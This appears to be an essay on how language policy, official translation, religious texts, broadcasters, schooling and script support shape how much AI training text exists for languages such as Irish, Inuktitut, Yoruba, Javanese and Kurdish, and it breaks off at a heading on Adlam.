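The European Commission's translation department translated 2,499,000 pages in 2025, according to the Commission's *Key figures for 2025*. European Movement Ireland counts about 4,000 translators across the EU institutions and puts the cost of all translation and interpretation at around €1.1 billion a year, less than 1% of the EU budget. The institutions also buy translations from outside suppliers. A call for tenders on TED (2026), the EU's website for public contracts, sought a supplier to translate standardised trade mark texts into Maltese,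 for which there is probably little private demand.

The institutions store the results in a form that suits machine translation very well. Their system cuts each document into segments, usually sentences, and links each segment to its translations, so nobody has to match them afterwards. Since 1995 this material has gone into the Euramis database, which now holds over 100 billion tokens, or roughly 270 million pages, according to the European Commission. Ellinides gives its size as 2 billion sentences, with 400,000 more added every day.

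Outsiders cannot use Euramis directly, but since 2007 the EU's translation department has published an extract of EU legislation, the DGT-Translation Memory. Schlüter's *Statistics on the DGT-Translation Memory (DGT-TM)* counts 180 million segments and 3.1 billion words in it up to the 2024 release. If the totals for the DGT-TM and Euramis both count each language version separately, the public has access to about 9% of what Euramis contains.

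The Commission also used Euramis to train its machine translation service, eTranslation, which handled 19 million pages in its first year and 891 million in 2025. The Maltese trade mark tender includes "post-editing", which means correcting a machine's draft. Some newer official text therefore started as machine translation, and a model that trains on it is trained partly on an older model's output.

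Another popular corpus, Europarl, draws on the European Parliament's debates, but the multilingual record of those debates ends in 2011. The Parliament's own rules of procedure had required it to translate every debate, and it changed those rules to save money. The EU still translates its legislation because a separate regulation requires it. Europarl left out Maltese and Irish, the two official languages that probably needed it most.

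### Maltese and Irish

Maltese became an official EU language when Malta joined in 2004. The EU institutions had the existing body of EU law translated into Maltese, as they did for every new official language before Irish. The first public release of these translations, in 2007, contained 20.7 million words of Maltese.

It contained no Irish, although Ireland had been a member since 1973. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council* (2021) explains why. Ireland did not ask for Irish to be an official language until 2005. Irish became one in 2007, but with an exemption because there were too few translators. The only EU legislation that had to appear in Irish was regulations adopted jointly by the Parliament and the Council. The Council extended the exemption in 2010, then agreed, at Ireland's request, to phase it out. Translation became mandatory for joint directives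 in 2017, joint decisions in 2018, the Council's own acts in 2020 and the Commission's in 2021. The exemption ended on 1 January 2022.

Schlüter's figures make it possible to follow the effect. The table shows the number of segments in selected releases.

| Release | Irish | Maltese | German | Irish as share of German (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,127 | 461,298 | 472,385 | 2 |
| 2018 | 30,014 | 298,275 | 300,062 | 10 |
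| 2020 | 53,428 | 263,846 | 265,248 | 20 |
| 2021 | 93,765 | 393,280 | 440,635 | 21 |
| 2022 | 333,797 | 405,142 | 425,292 | 78 |
| 2023 | 397,223 | 406,672 | 457,343 | 87 |
| 2024 | 514,549 | 523,751 | 548,073 | 94 |

The statistics date from March 2024 and already include a full-sized release for that year, so each release probably consists mostly of the previous year's texts. The jump in the 2022 release would then match January 2021, when the duty was extended to the Commission's own acts, a step the Commission had called the most substantial.

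Between the 2021 and 2024 releases, the number of Irish segments grew more than fivefold, while Maltese grew by a third and German by a quarter. Neither the number of Irish speakers nor Ireland's wealth could have changed enough in three years to produce that. The growth came from the rule, which requires exactly this kind of text. These counts don't show whether people now write more Irish elsewhere.

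Official status alone had produced very little Irish text. In 2020, thirteen years after Irish became an official EU language, the institutions translated only 1.1% of EU documents into it, according to European Movement Ireland. Translating more required staff as well as a legal duty, and few were available to hire. Recruitment competitions for permanent staff produced 10 translators in 2017 and 15 in 2019. The institutions also ran 42 selection procedures for temporary staff, and Ireland had been funding university courses to train candidates since 2007. The number of Irish-language staff rose from 58 in 2016 to 138 in April 2021 and about 200 in 2022.

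An internal Commission estimate put the cost of Irish as a full working language at about €44 million a year. The 11 million Irish words in the 2024 release are a by-product of a service that the EU has to provide anyway. The spending would be very poor value if its only purpose were to produce training data.

Unlike Maltese, Irish also has a backlog of untranslated older law. Across all releases, Maltese has 6.56 million segments and Irish has 1.57 million, and about four fifths of the Irish segments arrived in the last three releases. The two collections now grow at nearly the same pace, so the Irish one will not catch up unless somebody translates the older law. The institutions had translated 15,109 pages of it by 2021.

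Bilingual text can exist for decades without being much use as data, as Ireland's legislation shows. In 2022, researchers in Dublin converted Acts from 1960 to 2018 into files that translation software can read (Science Foundation Ireland, *Curated Primary Legislation Data to Support Irish Language Technology*, 2022). They gave the files to the Irish parliament's translators, who could then reuse their section's earlier translations.

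The EU produces far less spoken Irish than written Irish. The Commission's interpretation service received only one request to interpret into Irish between 2016 and 2020. The European Parliament will not offer full interpretation for Irish or Maltese until at least 2029, which limits the recordings that could help with speech recognition.

It is not clear how much this legal text helps a model with ordinary language. In July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released a model trained on Euramis and based on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model by the French company Mistral. The Commission says the project has at least a billion tokens for each low-resource language. Slator (2026), a trade publication, reports that the new model beat the original in every language tested. However, the test consisted of EU institutional texts, the same kind of writing the model was trained on. A model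 could improve a lot on such texts in Maltese and still be poor at everyday conversation in the language.

### Catalan without EU status

Catalan has some 10 million speakers, about twenty times as many as Maltese, but the DGT-Translation Memory contains no Catalan. In 2023, Spain asked the EU to make Catalan, Basque and Galician official languages, which requires the agreement of every member state. Catalan News' *EU again discusses official-language status for Catalan without reaching decision* (2026) reports that ministers discussed the request again for seven minutes on 22 September 2026 and made no decision. Spain's foreign minister had suggested blocking EU enlargement over the issue. If Montenegro joins in 2028, as expected, Montenegrin would become an official EU language, though the country has little more than 600,000 people.

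Catalan does have other institutional support, however. It has been co-official in Spain since 1978, and the Catalan government publishes its official gazette in Catalan and Spanish, which researchers have turned into a parallel corpus. Developers also include Catalan voluntarily. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a model that covers the 24 official EU languages and 11 others, including Catalan and Galician but not Basque, which has the same EU status as those two.

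Someone who wants to build a Maltese–Finnish translator can start with millions of matched sentences of EU law, because both are official EU languages. Catalan is not, so a developer pairing it with Finnish has no such source and would probably have to go through Spanish or English.

### Nunavut's parliamentary record

A very small parliament can also supply a lot of text. The Legislative Assembly of Nunavut, a territory in the Canadian Arctic, has published its debates in English and Inuktitut, an Inuit language, since the territory was created in 1999. Joanis, Knowles and colleagues turned 687 days of these debates into a corpus of about 1.3 million sentence pairs, which was then, to their knowledge, the largest parallel corpus for any Indigenous language of the Americas (*The Nunavut Hansard Inuktitut–English Parallel Corpus 3.0 with Preliminary Machine Translation Results*, 2020).

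The Nunavut Hansard corpus, taken from the proceedings of the territory's legislative assembly, has 8.07 million words of Inuktitut. Nunavut had 35,944 inhabitants in 2016, and 65.3% of them had a variety of the language as their mother tongue, so the corpus has about 340 words per speaker in the territory. FineWeb2 has only seven words of Amharic per speaker. This comparison understates the difference, because an Inuktitut word often expresses as much as several English words.

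The researchers did not get ready-made matches like those in Euramis. The assembly gave them Word documents, and they had to work out which sentences belonged together:

1. A program paired paragraphs by comparing their lengths.
2. Within each pair of paragraphs, it paired sentences in the same way.
3. From these rough matches, it learned which Inuktitut and English words tend to occur together, and used this to pair the paragraphs again.
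4. It then paired the sentences again with the same word knowledge.

Two Inuktitut speakers matched about 12,000 sentences by hand so that the researchers could measure the errors. Splitting the long Inuktitut words into shorter pieces reduced the error rate from 10.2% to 6.6%.

Until about 2005, when a member of the assembly spoke in Inuktitut, an interpreter translated the speech live into English, staff transcribed the English, and a translator turned the transcript back into Inuktitut for the record. Since then, the Inuktitut and English versions have each been transcripts of either the speech or the live interpretation. The early part of the corpus is therefore a poor guide to how members spoke.

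It is also very repetitive and narrow. When Joanis and colleagues removed every sentence pair that had appeared on an earlier date, their test days shrank by 44% on average. They warn that their translation scores are high largely because parliamentary language is formulaic, and do not represent translation in general.

An experiment with debates from Nunavut's legislature suggests how narrow parliamentary text is. Researchers trained two translation systems on equal amounts of text, one from the assembly's early years and the other from its most recent debates, more than a decade later. They tested both on debates from June 2017 and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. From Inuktitut into English, the system trained on older text scored 18.6 and the one trained on recent text scored 29.1. The assembly, the languages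 and the amount of text were the same, so the difference must come from changes in what members talked about and in how staff produced the record. If the record of a single parliament can change that much over time, a system trained on it would probably have much more difficulty with text messages or conversations in a clinic.

Even with a corpus of this size, a model can learn less about Inuktitut than it can about English from the same debates. *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* (2020) reports that each distinct word form occurs in the record an average of 344 times in English but only seven times in Inuktitut, which builds long words out of many parts. Most Inuktitut forms therefore occur too rarely for a model to learn them as whole words.

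### Official in name only

Irish between 2007 and 2016 was an official EU language in which the EU published very little. Many African languages have been in this position for much longer. Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Are We?*, compared the number of Indigenous languages in several countries with the number that have some kind of recognition:

| Country | Indigenous languages | Recognised | Kind of recognition |
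|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 512 | 3 | Regional |
| Ghana | 73 | 10 | Institutional use |
| Tanzania | 118 | 1 | National, alongside English |
| South Africa | 20 | 12 | Institutional use |

The rows are not directly comparable, because regional recognition in Nigeria differs greatly from national status in Tanzania. Counting languages can also mislead. Tanzania recognises only one of its 118 languages, Swahili, but most Tanzanians speak it.

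Official recognition of a language often changes little. The African Union recognises Swahili as an official language, yet Adebara and colleagues found its website and official documents in English and French. They describe the same pattern within countries, where governments and major newspapers publish mostly in English, French or Portuguese. The EU's language regulation, by contrast, specifies which documents must appear in each language, and the EU has a budget for translators. Recognition with neither a publication requirement nor a translation budget doesn't produce any text.

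### What the Sahara benchmark measures

Adebara and colleagues argue that language policy directly affects how well AI models work. Their evidence comes from Sahara, a set of tests for African languages that they assembled from 30 public datasets. Its 16 tasks include translation, summarising, reading comprehension, maths problems and finding names in a text. They gave 13 models a few examples of each task and tested them on a sample of 600 items per task.

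Sahara covers 517 languages, but for 472 of them the only task is language identification, where a model has to name the language of a text. A sample of 600 items across 517 languages averages barely more than one item per language. The benchmark therefore provides almost no information about how well a model can understand or write the great majority of its languages.

The best overall score was 38.9, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This number has no clear meaning, since it averages percentages of correct answers with BLEU and other scores for generated text. Comparing scores within the translation task is more useful. The same model scored around 19 BLEU when translating into English and only about 9 when translating from English into African languages. Models are apparently worse at writing these languages than at understanding them, though part of the difference may come from the measure. Joanis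 and colleagues point out that BLEU counts a word with one wrong ending as completely wrong, which penalises languages with complex words.

All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The 2026 translation tests by Burkert and colleagues are a better guide to newer models, and in those tests quality was still closely related to the amount of web text.

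Adebara and colleagues note in Sahara that the 45 languages with more than one dataset generally have official status or are spoken by a large part of a country's population. Sahara does not separate these two explanations with a statistical test, so it does not show that policy causes poor performance. Some of its figures also fit the policy explanation badly. Yoruba has ten datasets and Hausa nine, although Nigeria recognises them only regionally. Swahili has fewer than Yoruba, despite being a national language and an official language of the African Union.

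The number of datasets is also a questionable measure of the effects of policy. Academic researchers made most of these datasets, often by translating English ones, so the number partly reflects researchers' interests. Amharic has the most, with 11, but very little ordinary web text for its number of speakers.

When Occhini and colleagues ranked languages by number of AI models, nearly all of the top 116 or so were official languages of states or international bodies. This pattern, too, could arise because official status helps or because states tend to choose large languages with an established written form. The Irish figures are more convincing than either study because they track a single language whose status changed. However, they cover only official text. Showing that policy affects AI performance would require testing models on everyday Irish before and after the additional text went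 into training.

### Bible translations

Churches and missionary societies have translated texts into far more languages than governments publish in. Because Bible verses are numbered, a researcher can match a verse in Inuktitut to the same verse in Quechua without the alignment work that the Nunavut debates required.

Several of the collections with the widest language coverage depend on religious material. JW300, which Željko Agić and Ivan Vulić released in 2019, contained text from Jehovah's Witnesses publications in more than 300 languages, with an average of about 100,000 sentence pairs per language pair. In 2023 Meta built speech recognition for over 1,100 languages, mainly from recordings of people reading the New Testament aloud. No government or company had recordings with matching text in nearly as many languages.

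The main limitation of Bible text is its size. The Inuktitut Bible in *Neural Polysynthetic Language Modelling* has 31,103 lines and about 460,000 words, while the Nunavut debates have 1.3 million lines. A language community can keep producing debates and news, but a second Bible translation mostly repeats the content of the first.

Bible translations and recordings also have limits as training data. A Bible has many words for sacrifice, kinship and farming, but none for vaccines, bank accounts or mobile phones. Translators may choose a formal or old-fashioned style that few people use in conversation. The recordings usually have a single reader, so a speech system trained on them gets only careful reading in one voice and one accent. Because the text is a translation, it contains few of the jokes, idioms and local references that speakers would use with each other.

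This matters most for the many languages with little other text online. A language with a Bible translation is more likely to have an AI model, but a model trained mainly on scripture may be of little use to someone asking about a crop disease.

### Foreign-funded broadcasters

The BBC World Service and Voice of America, which the British and US governments fund in part or in full, publish news in dozens of languages. Their websites are valuable because they contain modern prose by professional journalists on a wide range of subjects. In some languages, they are among the few outlets that publish written news every day.

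Occhini and colleagues count about 85 million speakers of Nigerian Pidgin but only 10 AI models for it. The language has no official status in Nigeria. The BBC opened a Pidgin service in 2017, as part of an expansion that also included Yoruba, Igbo, Amharic and Tigrinya. The BBC had to settle on a spelling for a language that was mostly spoken, and it has published articles in Pidgin steadily since then.

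Researchers have used BBC text heavily. In 2021 Tahmid Hasan and colleagues released XL-Sum, which pairs about a million BBC articles in 44 languages with their summaries. Adebara and colleagues used it for part of Sahara's summarising and headline-writing tasks. Some of the evidence on how well AI writes African languages therefore comes from comparing its output with the BBC's own summaries and headlines.

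News text covers more subjects than scripture or legislation, but foreign broadcasters concentrate on politics, conflict and international affairs, and their journalists often adapt stories from English. The broadcasters choose their languages for reasons of foreign policy, which have little to do with how much text a language already has.

Voice of America (VOA) articles written by US government employees are in the public domain in the United States, so researchers can copy and redistribute them, whereas the BBC keeps the copyright in its articles. In 2022 Chester Palen-Michel, June Kim and Constantine Lignos relied on this status to publish Multilingual Open Text, a collection of 2.8 million VOA articles in 44 languages.

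In March 2025 President Trump ordered deep cuts to the agency that runs Voice of America (VOA). Managers put almost all of VOA's staff on leave, and most of its nearly 50 language services stopped publishing. Only a handful were producing news that summer.

Developers can still train on the more than two decades of VOA text that researchers and crawlers copied before the cuts, but they have lost most of the new supply. This hardly matters for Indonesian, which has a large press of its own. It matters more for a language such as Tigrinya, which has fewer sources of recent news and very few that allow free reuse. An archive that stops in 2025 also loses value as new names, events and technical terms appear. In the Nunavut experiment, the system trained on debates from more than a decade earlier scored about ten points lower, which gives some idea of how large the loss can become.

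## Schooling, language bans and single-language policies

Parliaments and broadcasters can supply millions of words of text in a language, but there will be billions only if many ordinary people write in it. Most people write in the language they learned to write at school. Someone who learned to read and write only in English may speak Igbo all day and still post reviews, ask questions on forums and run a business page in English.

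### From speaking to writing

*Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026) takes up the linguist Britta Schneider's argument that mass schooling helped make language models possible. Schools taught millions of people one standard form of a language, and those people produced a large amount of text uniform enough for a model to find statistical patterns in it. For example, if writers spell a common word in four ways, each spelling appears about a quarter as often in the training data, and the model has to learn that the four belong together.

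Small differences in schooling can multiply into large differences in text. Suppose two languages have 10 million speakers each. If 90% of speakers can write the first language and 10% of those do so in public, it has 900,000 public writers. If 20% can write the second and 2% of those do so in public, it has 40,000. The first language then has more than 22 times as many public writers as the second.

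Researchers have tested whether pupils can read their home language, and they have counted the words online. They have mostly inferred the link between childhood lessons and what adults later write in public.

*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes HPLT v2, a web corpus with word counts for 193 languages. Its developers cleaned pages that Common Crawl and the Internet Archive collected between 2012 and 2023. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) describes a successor two to three times as large, so the totals below are on the low side, but the ratios between languages matter more here. The speaker numbers for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba come from USAID's *Language of Instruction Country Profile* (2021) and cover Nigeria only.

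| Language | Speakers (millions) | Words in HPLT v2 (millions) | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 1,536 | 4,150 |
| Indonesian | 200 | 54,620 | 270 |
| Somali | 24 | 389 | 16 |
| Hausa | 54 | 153 | 2.8 |
| Javanese | 69 | 138 | 2.0 |
| Igbo | 29 | 38 | 1.3 |
| Yoruba | 42 | 43 | 1.0 |

### Nigeria: schooling in a colonial language

Nigeria became independent from Britain in 1960 and kept English as the language of government, examinations and most schooling. According to USAID's profile, 104 million of the country's 195.9 million people speak English as a second language, so nearly half of Nigerians may not speak it.

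Nigeria's 2013 education policy required primary schools to teach in the local language for three years and then switch gradually to English. In November 2022 the government extended local-language teaching to all six years of primary school. The education minister acknowledged that developing the materials would take a lot of work (Africanews, *nigeria to abolish english language for teaching in primary schools*, 2022). On 12 November 2025 a later minister, Tunji Alausa, cancelled the policy and made English the language of instruction from pre-primary school to university (Global Voices, *Nigeria scraps mother tongue education policy*, 2025).

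The six-year rule lasted less than three years, and a child who started school under it in 2023 was about eight when it ended, so it cannot have had a visible effect on web text.

The three-year rule was in place for much longer, but many schools ignored it. USAID cites a survey of 100 teachers in Gusau, a city in north-west Nigeria, in which 26% knew of the policy's provisions for multilingual teaching and 7% applied them. Some 93% lacked the materials to teach in a local language. Textbooks for every subject except Nigerian Languages were in English, so teachers who used Hausa had to translate during the lesson.

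Reading tests show the effect. A government report on early reading in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba found that many pupils understood the language but struggled to read it (cited in Nwoda and Ugwuanyi, *Nigeria's new English-only language policy ignores classroom and social realities*, 2026). In a study cited in LEAP Africa's *The Promise of Education* (2025), only 10% of Nigerian women who had finished primary school could read a single sentence in their native language.

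Many Nigerian children don't learn to read well in any language, though. ICIR's *SPECIAL REPORT* cites a 2015 survey in which only 44% of public primary school pupils could read in English or one of the three main Nigerian languages. The shortage of people who write Yoruba is therefore partly due to low literacy in general.

Alausa defended the switch to English by saying that exam failure rates were high in the regions that had gone furthest with mother-tongue teaching. He also pointed out that national exams are in English, and that teachers in mixed areas often come from a different language group than their pupils. The journalist Adigun reported the minister as saying that in Ajegunle, a part of Lagos, most residents have roots in the south-east but 90% of the teachers are from the south-west. Tosin Adeoti, a commentator whom Global Voices quotes, argues that a country with 500 languages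 cannot train teachers and print textbooks for dozens of them at once. Adeoti would make mother-tongue classes compulsory but teach other subjects in English.

The regional comparison is weak evidence, because the north, where schools use local languages more, is also much poorer. UNICEF's *Foundational Literacy and Numeracy in Nigeria* gives a literacy rate of 89% for children who complete Grade 5 in Lagos, compared with 14% in Sokoto, a northern state. In *Language of instruction policy in Nigeria*, Obiakor tried to allow for such differences by comparing pupils in English-language classes with otherwise similar pupils in local-language classes, and the English group still did better. This is stronger evidence than the minister's, but the method can only adjust for differences that the survey recorded.

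An experiment at the University of Ife in the 1970s had the opposite result. Critics of the new policy, writing on allAfrica, say that children taught in Yoruba for six years ended up ahead in all subjects, including English. The Ife researchers had prepared books and trained teachers. Most Nigerian schools have neither, which may explain why the two studies' results differ.

The language of instruction may matter less for the supply of text than whether children learn to write their own language. A school that otherwise uses English could still produce people who write Yoruba if it taught a good daily Yoruba class. Nigeria's curriculum already includes such a subject, but the reading results suggest that it often fails.

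The word counts are some indirect evidence that schooling matters. Hausa, the main language of northern Nigeria, has two to three times as many words per speaker as Igbo or Yoruba, even though literacy is lower in the north. However, the true figure for Hausa is lower because many people in neighbouring Niger also speak it, and some of the text may come from the several foreign broadcasters that publish in Hausa.

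Somali is a more striking comparison, with 16 words per speaker. Somalia's government adopted a Latin alphabet for the language in 1972, made it the language of administration and schools, and sent students into the countryside to teach people to read. Somalia is poorer than Nigeria and had no functioning central government for much of the period after 1991, so wealth cannot explain Somali's lead. But Somalis also have a large diaspora in rich countries, and no other Indigenous language in Somalia competes with Somali on the same scale.

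### Indonesia and Pakistan: one national language

Indonesia replaced a colonial language with a local one, but Javanese, its most common mother tongue, still has very little text. Nationalists adopted Malay as the language of unity in 1928, calling it Indonesian, and the 1945 constitution made it the state language. Few people then spoke Malay as their first language, while Javanese was the mother tongue of roughly two fifths of the population. Schools today teach in Indonesian, although the law allows regional languages in the first years. In the Javanese-speaking provinces, pupils also study Javanese for a few hours a week.

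Defenders of this policy have a strong case. Malay was already the trade language of the islands, and choosing Javanese, the language of the largest group, would have given an advantage to people who were already likely to dominate the new state. Almost all Indonesians can now speak a common language, which makes it easier to study, find work and deal with officials anywhere in the country.

A common language also concentrates text. Indonesian has 54.6 billion words in HPLT v2, so Javanese speakers who know Indonesian well can use AI systems in a well-supported language. The shortage of Javanese text is a bigger problem for people who don't speak Indonesian well, and for anyone who wants Javanese itself to remain useful.

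Indonesian has about 135 times as many words per speaker as Javanese. Both are spoken in Indonesia, so national income cannot explain the gap. Sundanese, a language of western Java with over 30 million speakers, also has only about two words per speaker, which suggests that the cause is not specific to Javanese. Schooling could be the cause, but Indonesian is also the language of government, national television and the press, and the word counts cannot separate these influences.

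Javanese writers have another reason to choose Indonesian. Javanese has different everyday words for polite and familiar speech, and the right choice depends on the reader. This is awkward in a post that strangers will read, and Indonesian largely avoids the problem.

After independence in 1947, Pakistan's government pursued a single-language policy that promoted Urdu, the first language of a small minority, although more than half the population spoke Bengali. In 1952, police killed students demonstrating for Bengali to become an official language, as Ghosh and Chatterjee (2024) recount in *Misgendering and Assuming Gender in Machine Translation when Working with Low-Resource Languages*. Bengali later gained constitutional status, and East Pakistan became independent as Bangladesh in 1971.

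Punjabi is Pakistan's largest mother tongue, with over 80 million speakers, but most schools there teach in Urdu or English. In the Indian state of Punjab, schools teach in Punjabi, the official language. India's roughly 33 million Punjabi speakers use a different script from Pakistan's. The HPLT v2 dataset contains 372 million words in the Indian script, or about 11 per speaker in India, and has no entry for the Pakistani script.

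The missing entry is weaker evidence for the effect of schooling than it looks, because text may exist that the software had no label for in that script. Wikipedia's Punjabi edition in the Pakistani script actually has more articles than the Indian one, though article counts can mislead too. Neither measure is enough to establish how much Pakistanis write in Punjabi.

### Kurdish in Turkey and Iraq

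Turkey has restricted Kurdish for most of its history as a republic. It closed Kurdish schools in 1924. A 1983 law banned publications in any language that was not the first official language of a state Turkey recognised, which covered Kurdish without naming it. Parliament repealed the law in 1991. State television opened a Kurdish channel in 2009, and schools began to offer optional Kurdish lessons in 2012. But the constitution still forbids schools from teaching any language except Turkish as a mother tongue, and in 2016 an emergency decree closed the country's only Kurdish-language daily newspaper.

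Successive Turkish governments have justified these rules by saying they protect national unity, because a second language of schooling would encourage separatism. Indonesia shows that a state can have a common language without banning others. Its founders also wanted unity, but they did not forbid people to publish in Javanese.

Iraq allowed Kurdish in some primary schools from 1931. The Kurdish region has run its own schools since 1991, and Iraq's 2005 constitution made Kurdish an official language alongside Arabic. The main written variety there is Sorani, also called Central Kurdish, whereas most Kurds in Turkey speak Kurmanji, or Northern Kurdish. Platzgummer and colleagues put the number of speakers of all Kurdish varieties at over 40 million.

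If language bans reduce the amount of text, Sorani should have more than Kurmanji. HPLT v2 contains less Sorani (143 million words) than Kurmanji (196 million), but Kurmanji probably has two to three times as many speakers. If so, Sorani has about one and a half to two times as much text per speaker, a small advantage given how differently Turkey and Iraq have treated Kurdish.

Neither variety is confined to one of the two countries, which would tend to hide the effect of a ban. Many Sorani speakers live in Iran, where schools do not teach in Kurdish. Kurmanji is also spoken in Syria and northern Iraq, and exiles in Europe have published in it for decades, out of reach of Turkish law. A better test would sort the Kurmanji pages by where their publishers are based.

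*Named Entity Recognition for the Kurdish Sorani Language* (2025) describes Sorani as having a substantial online presence in news media and state communications, but a less settled spelling than Kurmanji. *KurdSTS* (2025) also lists the lack of a standard spelling among the obstacles for languages such as Central Kurdish (Sorani). Official use can apparently produce text in a language before its spelling is standardized.

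Web crawls also miss some existing text. *KuBERT* (2025), which presents a Sorani language model, combined three collections totalling 296.5 million tokens, about twice the number of Sorani words in HPLT v2. Tokens and words are different units and the collections may overlap, so the real difference could be smaller.

The gap between Turkish and Kurmanji is much larger than the gap between the Kurdish varieties. HPLT v2 has 51.7 billion words of Turkish, or around 600 for each of Turkey's 85 million people. Even on a low estimate of 15 million speakers, Kurmanji has only 13 words per speaker. That is still far more than Yoruba has, although independent Nigeria never banned Yoruba. This suggests that a language can have very little text even without a ban. Political commitment and a diaspora with good internet access may have helped Kurmanji.

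### Boarding schools in North America

The governments of the United States and Canada tried to stop Indigenous children from speaking their languages at all. The Carlisle Indian Industrial School opened in Pennsylvania in 1879 and became a model for other boarding schools that took children far from their families. In 1887 the US Commissioner of Indian Affairs ordered schools on reservations, including mission schools, to teach only in English. In Canada, about 150,000 children attended residential schools, the last of which closed in the 1990s. Staff often punished children for speaking their own languages, and many former pupils did not pass them on.

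Unlike the policies in Nigeria or Indonesia, where Javanese still has tens of millions of speakers who could write in it, forced assimilation reduced the number of speakers, and with it the number of people who could ever write in the language. Measuring words per speaker can therefore hide the damage, because the amount of text and the number of speakers fall together.

The Cherokee had their own writing system from the 1820s and a newspaper in Cherokee and English from 1828, and they ran their own schools. The US government took over those schools around 1900 as it dismantled the Cherokee Nation's government. Today the Cherokee Nation has over 400,000 citizens, but only about 2,000 people speak the language, despite its established written tradition.

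Navajo still has about 170,000 speakers. One common explanation is that many Navajo children did not attend school until after the Second World War. They continued to speak the language, but few learned to write it. The Navajo Wikipedia has roughly 22,000 articles, many of them very short entries that editors made from templates.

HPLT v2 covers 193 languages, but none is an Indigenous language of North America, so better measures are hard to find. The software's limits partly explain this gap, since Nunavut's legislature alone has produced more than 8 million words of Inuktitut. But Nunavut is an exception because it has an Inuit majority and a government that works in Inuktitut.

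Nobody can say how much text these languages would have today without the boarding schools. Most had few speakers to begin with, and migration to cities, marriage outside the community and English-language television also drew people towards English. The schools' effect on speakers is well documented, mainly in the testimony of former pupils, but their effect on the amount of digital text is inferred from that evidence.

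Later policy can reverse some of the loss. New Zealand's schools also punished children for speaking Māori, but the country has supported Māori-language schools since the 1980s and made the language official in 1987. Just over 200,000 people can now hold a conversation in Māori, and HPLT v2 has 87 million words of it, about 400 per speaker. Some of that text is probably machine translation, which makes up a large part of the web text in many small languages. Even so, Māori has far more text per speaker than Hausa or Javanese.

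### Other explanations

The common explanation that some languages have little text because their speakers prefer speech to writing does not fit the large languages here very well. Somalis were famous for oral poetry and had no official writing system for their language until 1972, yet Somali has eight times as much text per speaker as Javanese, which has a written literature more than a thousand years old.

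Unsettled spelling is an obstacle, especially for small languages. Nwoda and Ugwuanyi note that many Nigerian languages have no agreed written form. But schools and governments usually decide whether a spelling spreads, as they did in Somalia, so this obstacle is partly a matter of policy.

Poor internet access reduces the amount of text from rural Nigeria, but it cannot explain why internet users in Java write in Indonesian or why Kurds in Istanbul write in Turkish.

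The most convincing alternative explanation is that bilingual people write in the language with more readers. A Yoruba speaker who writes in English can reach readers across Nigeria and much of the world, and may choose English even after excellent schooling in Yoruba. However, knowing a more widely read language does not necessarily stop people from writing in their own. Most Icelanders speak English well and still write a great deal in Icelandic, which they use throughout school.

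Schooling can also influence which language people prefer. In *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, Adelani (2022) attributes underrepresentation partly to a belief among speakers that their language is inferior to the colonial one. Nwoda and Ugwuanyi find that many Nigerian parents and students associate English with better careers, which is reasonable as long as exams and most professional jobs require it. A survey of bilingual adults about their schooling and what they write online could show how much of the preference comes from policy.

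In South Tyrol, a German-speaking area in northern Italy, the local dialect is largely absent from training data, even though the region is rich, almost everyone can read and write, and no language ban is currently in force. About 300,000 people speak the dialect every day, and Platzgummer and colleagues report that they also write it in informal messages. Schools teach them standard German, which they use when writing for people beyond those they know.

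Something similar may be true of Javanese and Kurdish. Khanna and Li acknowledge that their figures leave out private messages on services such as WhatsApp, where people may use these languages constantly. Crawlers cannot collect those messages, so millions of people can write a language every day and it may still have very little training data.

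## Writing systems, fonts and keyboards

People who can write a language still need devices that support its script. This is rarely a serious obstacle for languages written in Latin letters, but speakers of some other languages have waited decades for a working font and keyboard.

### What a computer needs

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the international standard, gives each character its own number, called a code point. A keyboard program turns a key press into a code point, a font supplies the shape on the screen, and layout software joins or reorders the shapes where the script requires it. Search compares code points, so it finds a word only if the writer and the searcher use the same code points for it.

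Pandey, a researcher who has written many proposals for new scripts, calls all this software the "full stack". The stack also includes locale data, such as month names and rules for sorting words.

Unicode now covers 172,808 characters but still lacks more than 150 scripts, according to *Assessing a Script's Unicode Readiness* by Hossain, Kansa and Dawkins.

Missing script support explains few of the largest gaps in training data. Yoruba, Igbo and Somali use Latin letters, and so does most Javanese text online. Amharic has its own script, but its locale data is at the highest of three levels, and FineWeb2 still has only seven words of Amharic per speaker.

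Where typing a script is awkward, people often use Latin letters instead. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CC-100* lists 164 megabytes of Bengali in Latin letters and 860 megabytes in Bengali script, in a corpus built from 2018 web crawls. Some of these writers may prefer Latin letters, but a model still has to learn two spellings of every word.

### Who proposes and pays

Anyone can propose a script for Unicode, but they must document the characters and show how people use them. A technical committee then reviews the proposal and votes on it. The Script Encoding Initiative, a small group at the University of California, Berkeley, prepares many of the proposals for minority and historical scripts.

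The group depends entirely on outside grants (Hossain and Anderson, 2025, *SEI Liaison Report*). The Mellon Foundation, a private American charity, is paying for its basic operations until August 2028. Earlier money came from private donors, UNESCO, a US humanities agency and Google. The Unicode Consortium, the non-profit organisation behind the standard, lets donors sponsor a character and spends some of the money on proposals. One of these grants paid for Pandey's work on the script of the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar. None of these funders is a government in Africa or Asia, where most of the unsupported scripts come from.

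Fonts and keyboards come mainly from technology companies and independent designers, and they can arrive long after Unicode assigns code points to a script. A scholar on the INDOLOGY mailing list describes this delay for Kharoṣṭhī, an ancient South Asian script. Unicode included it in 2004, but practical support took 21 years from the first designs. The first fully functional font existed only because Andrew Glass, one of the two people behind the encoding, made it.

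Volunteers supply much of the locale data. *Unicode CLDR 49 Released* (Unicode Consortium, 2026) reports 100 languages or regional varieties with enough data for a fully translated interface, 12 with enough for documents, and 73 with only enough to appear in a phone's language menu. The requirements rise with each release, so a language can drop a level if nobody keeps adding data.

### Adlam

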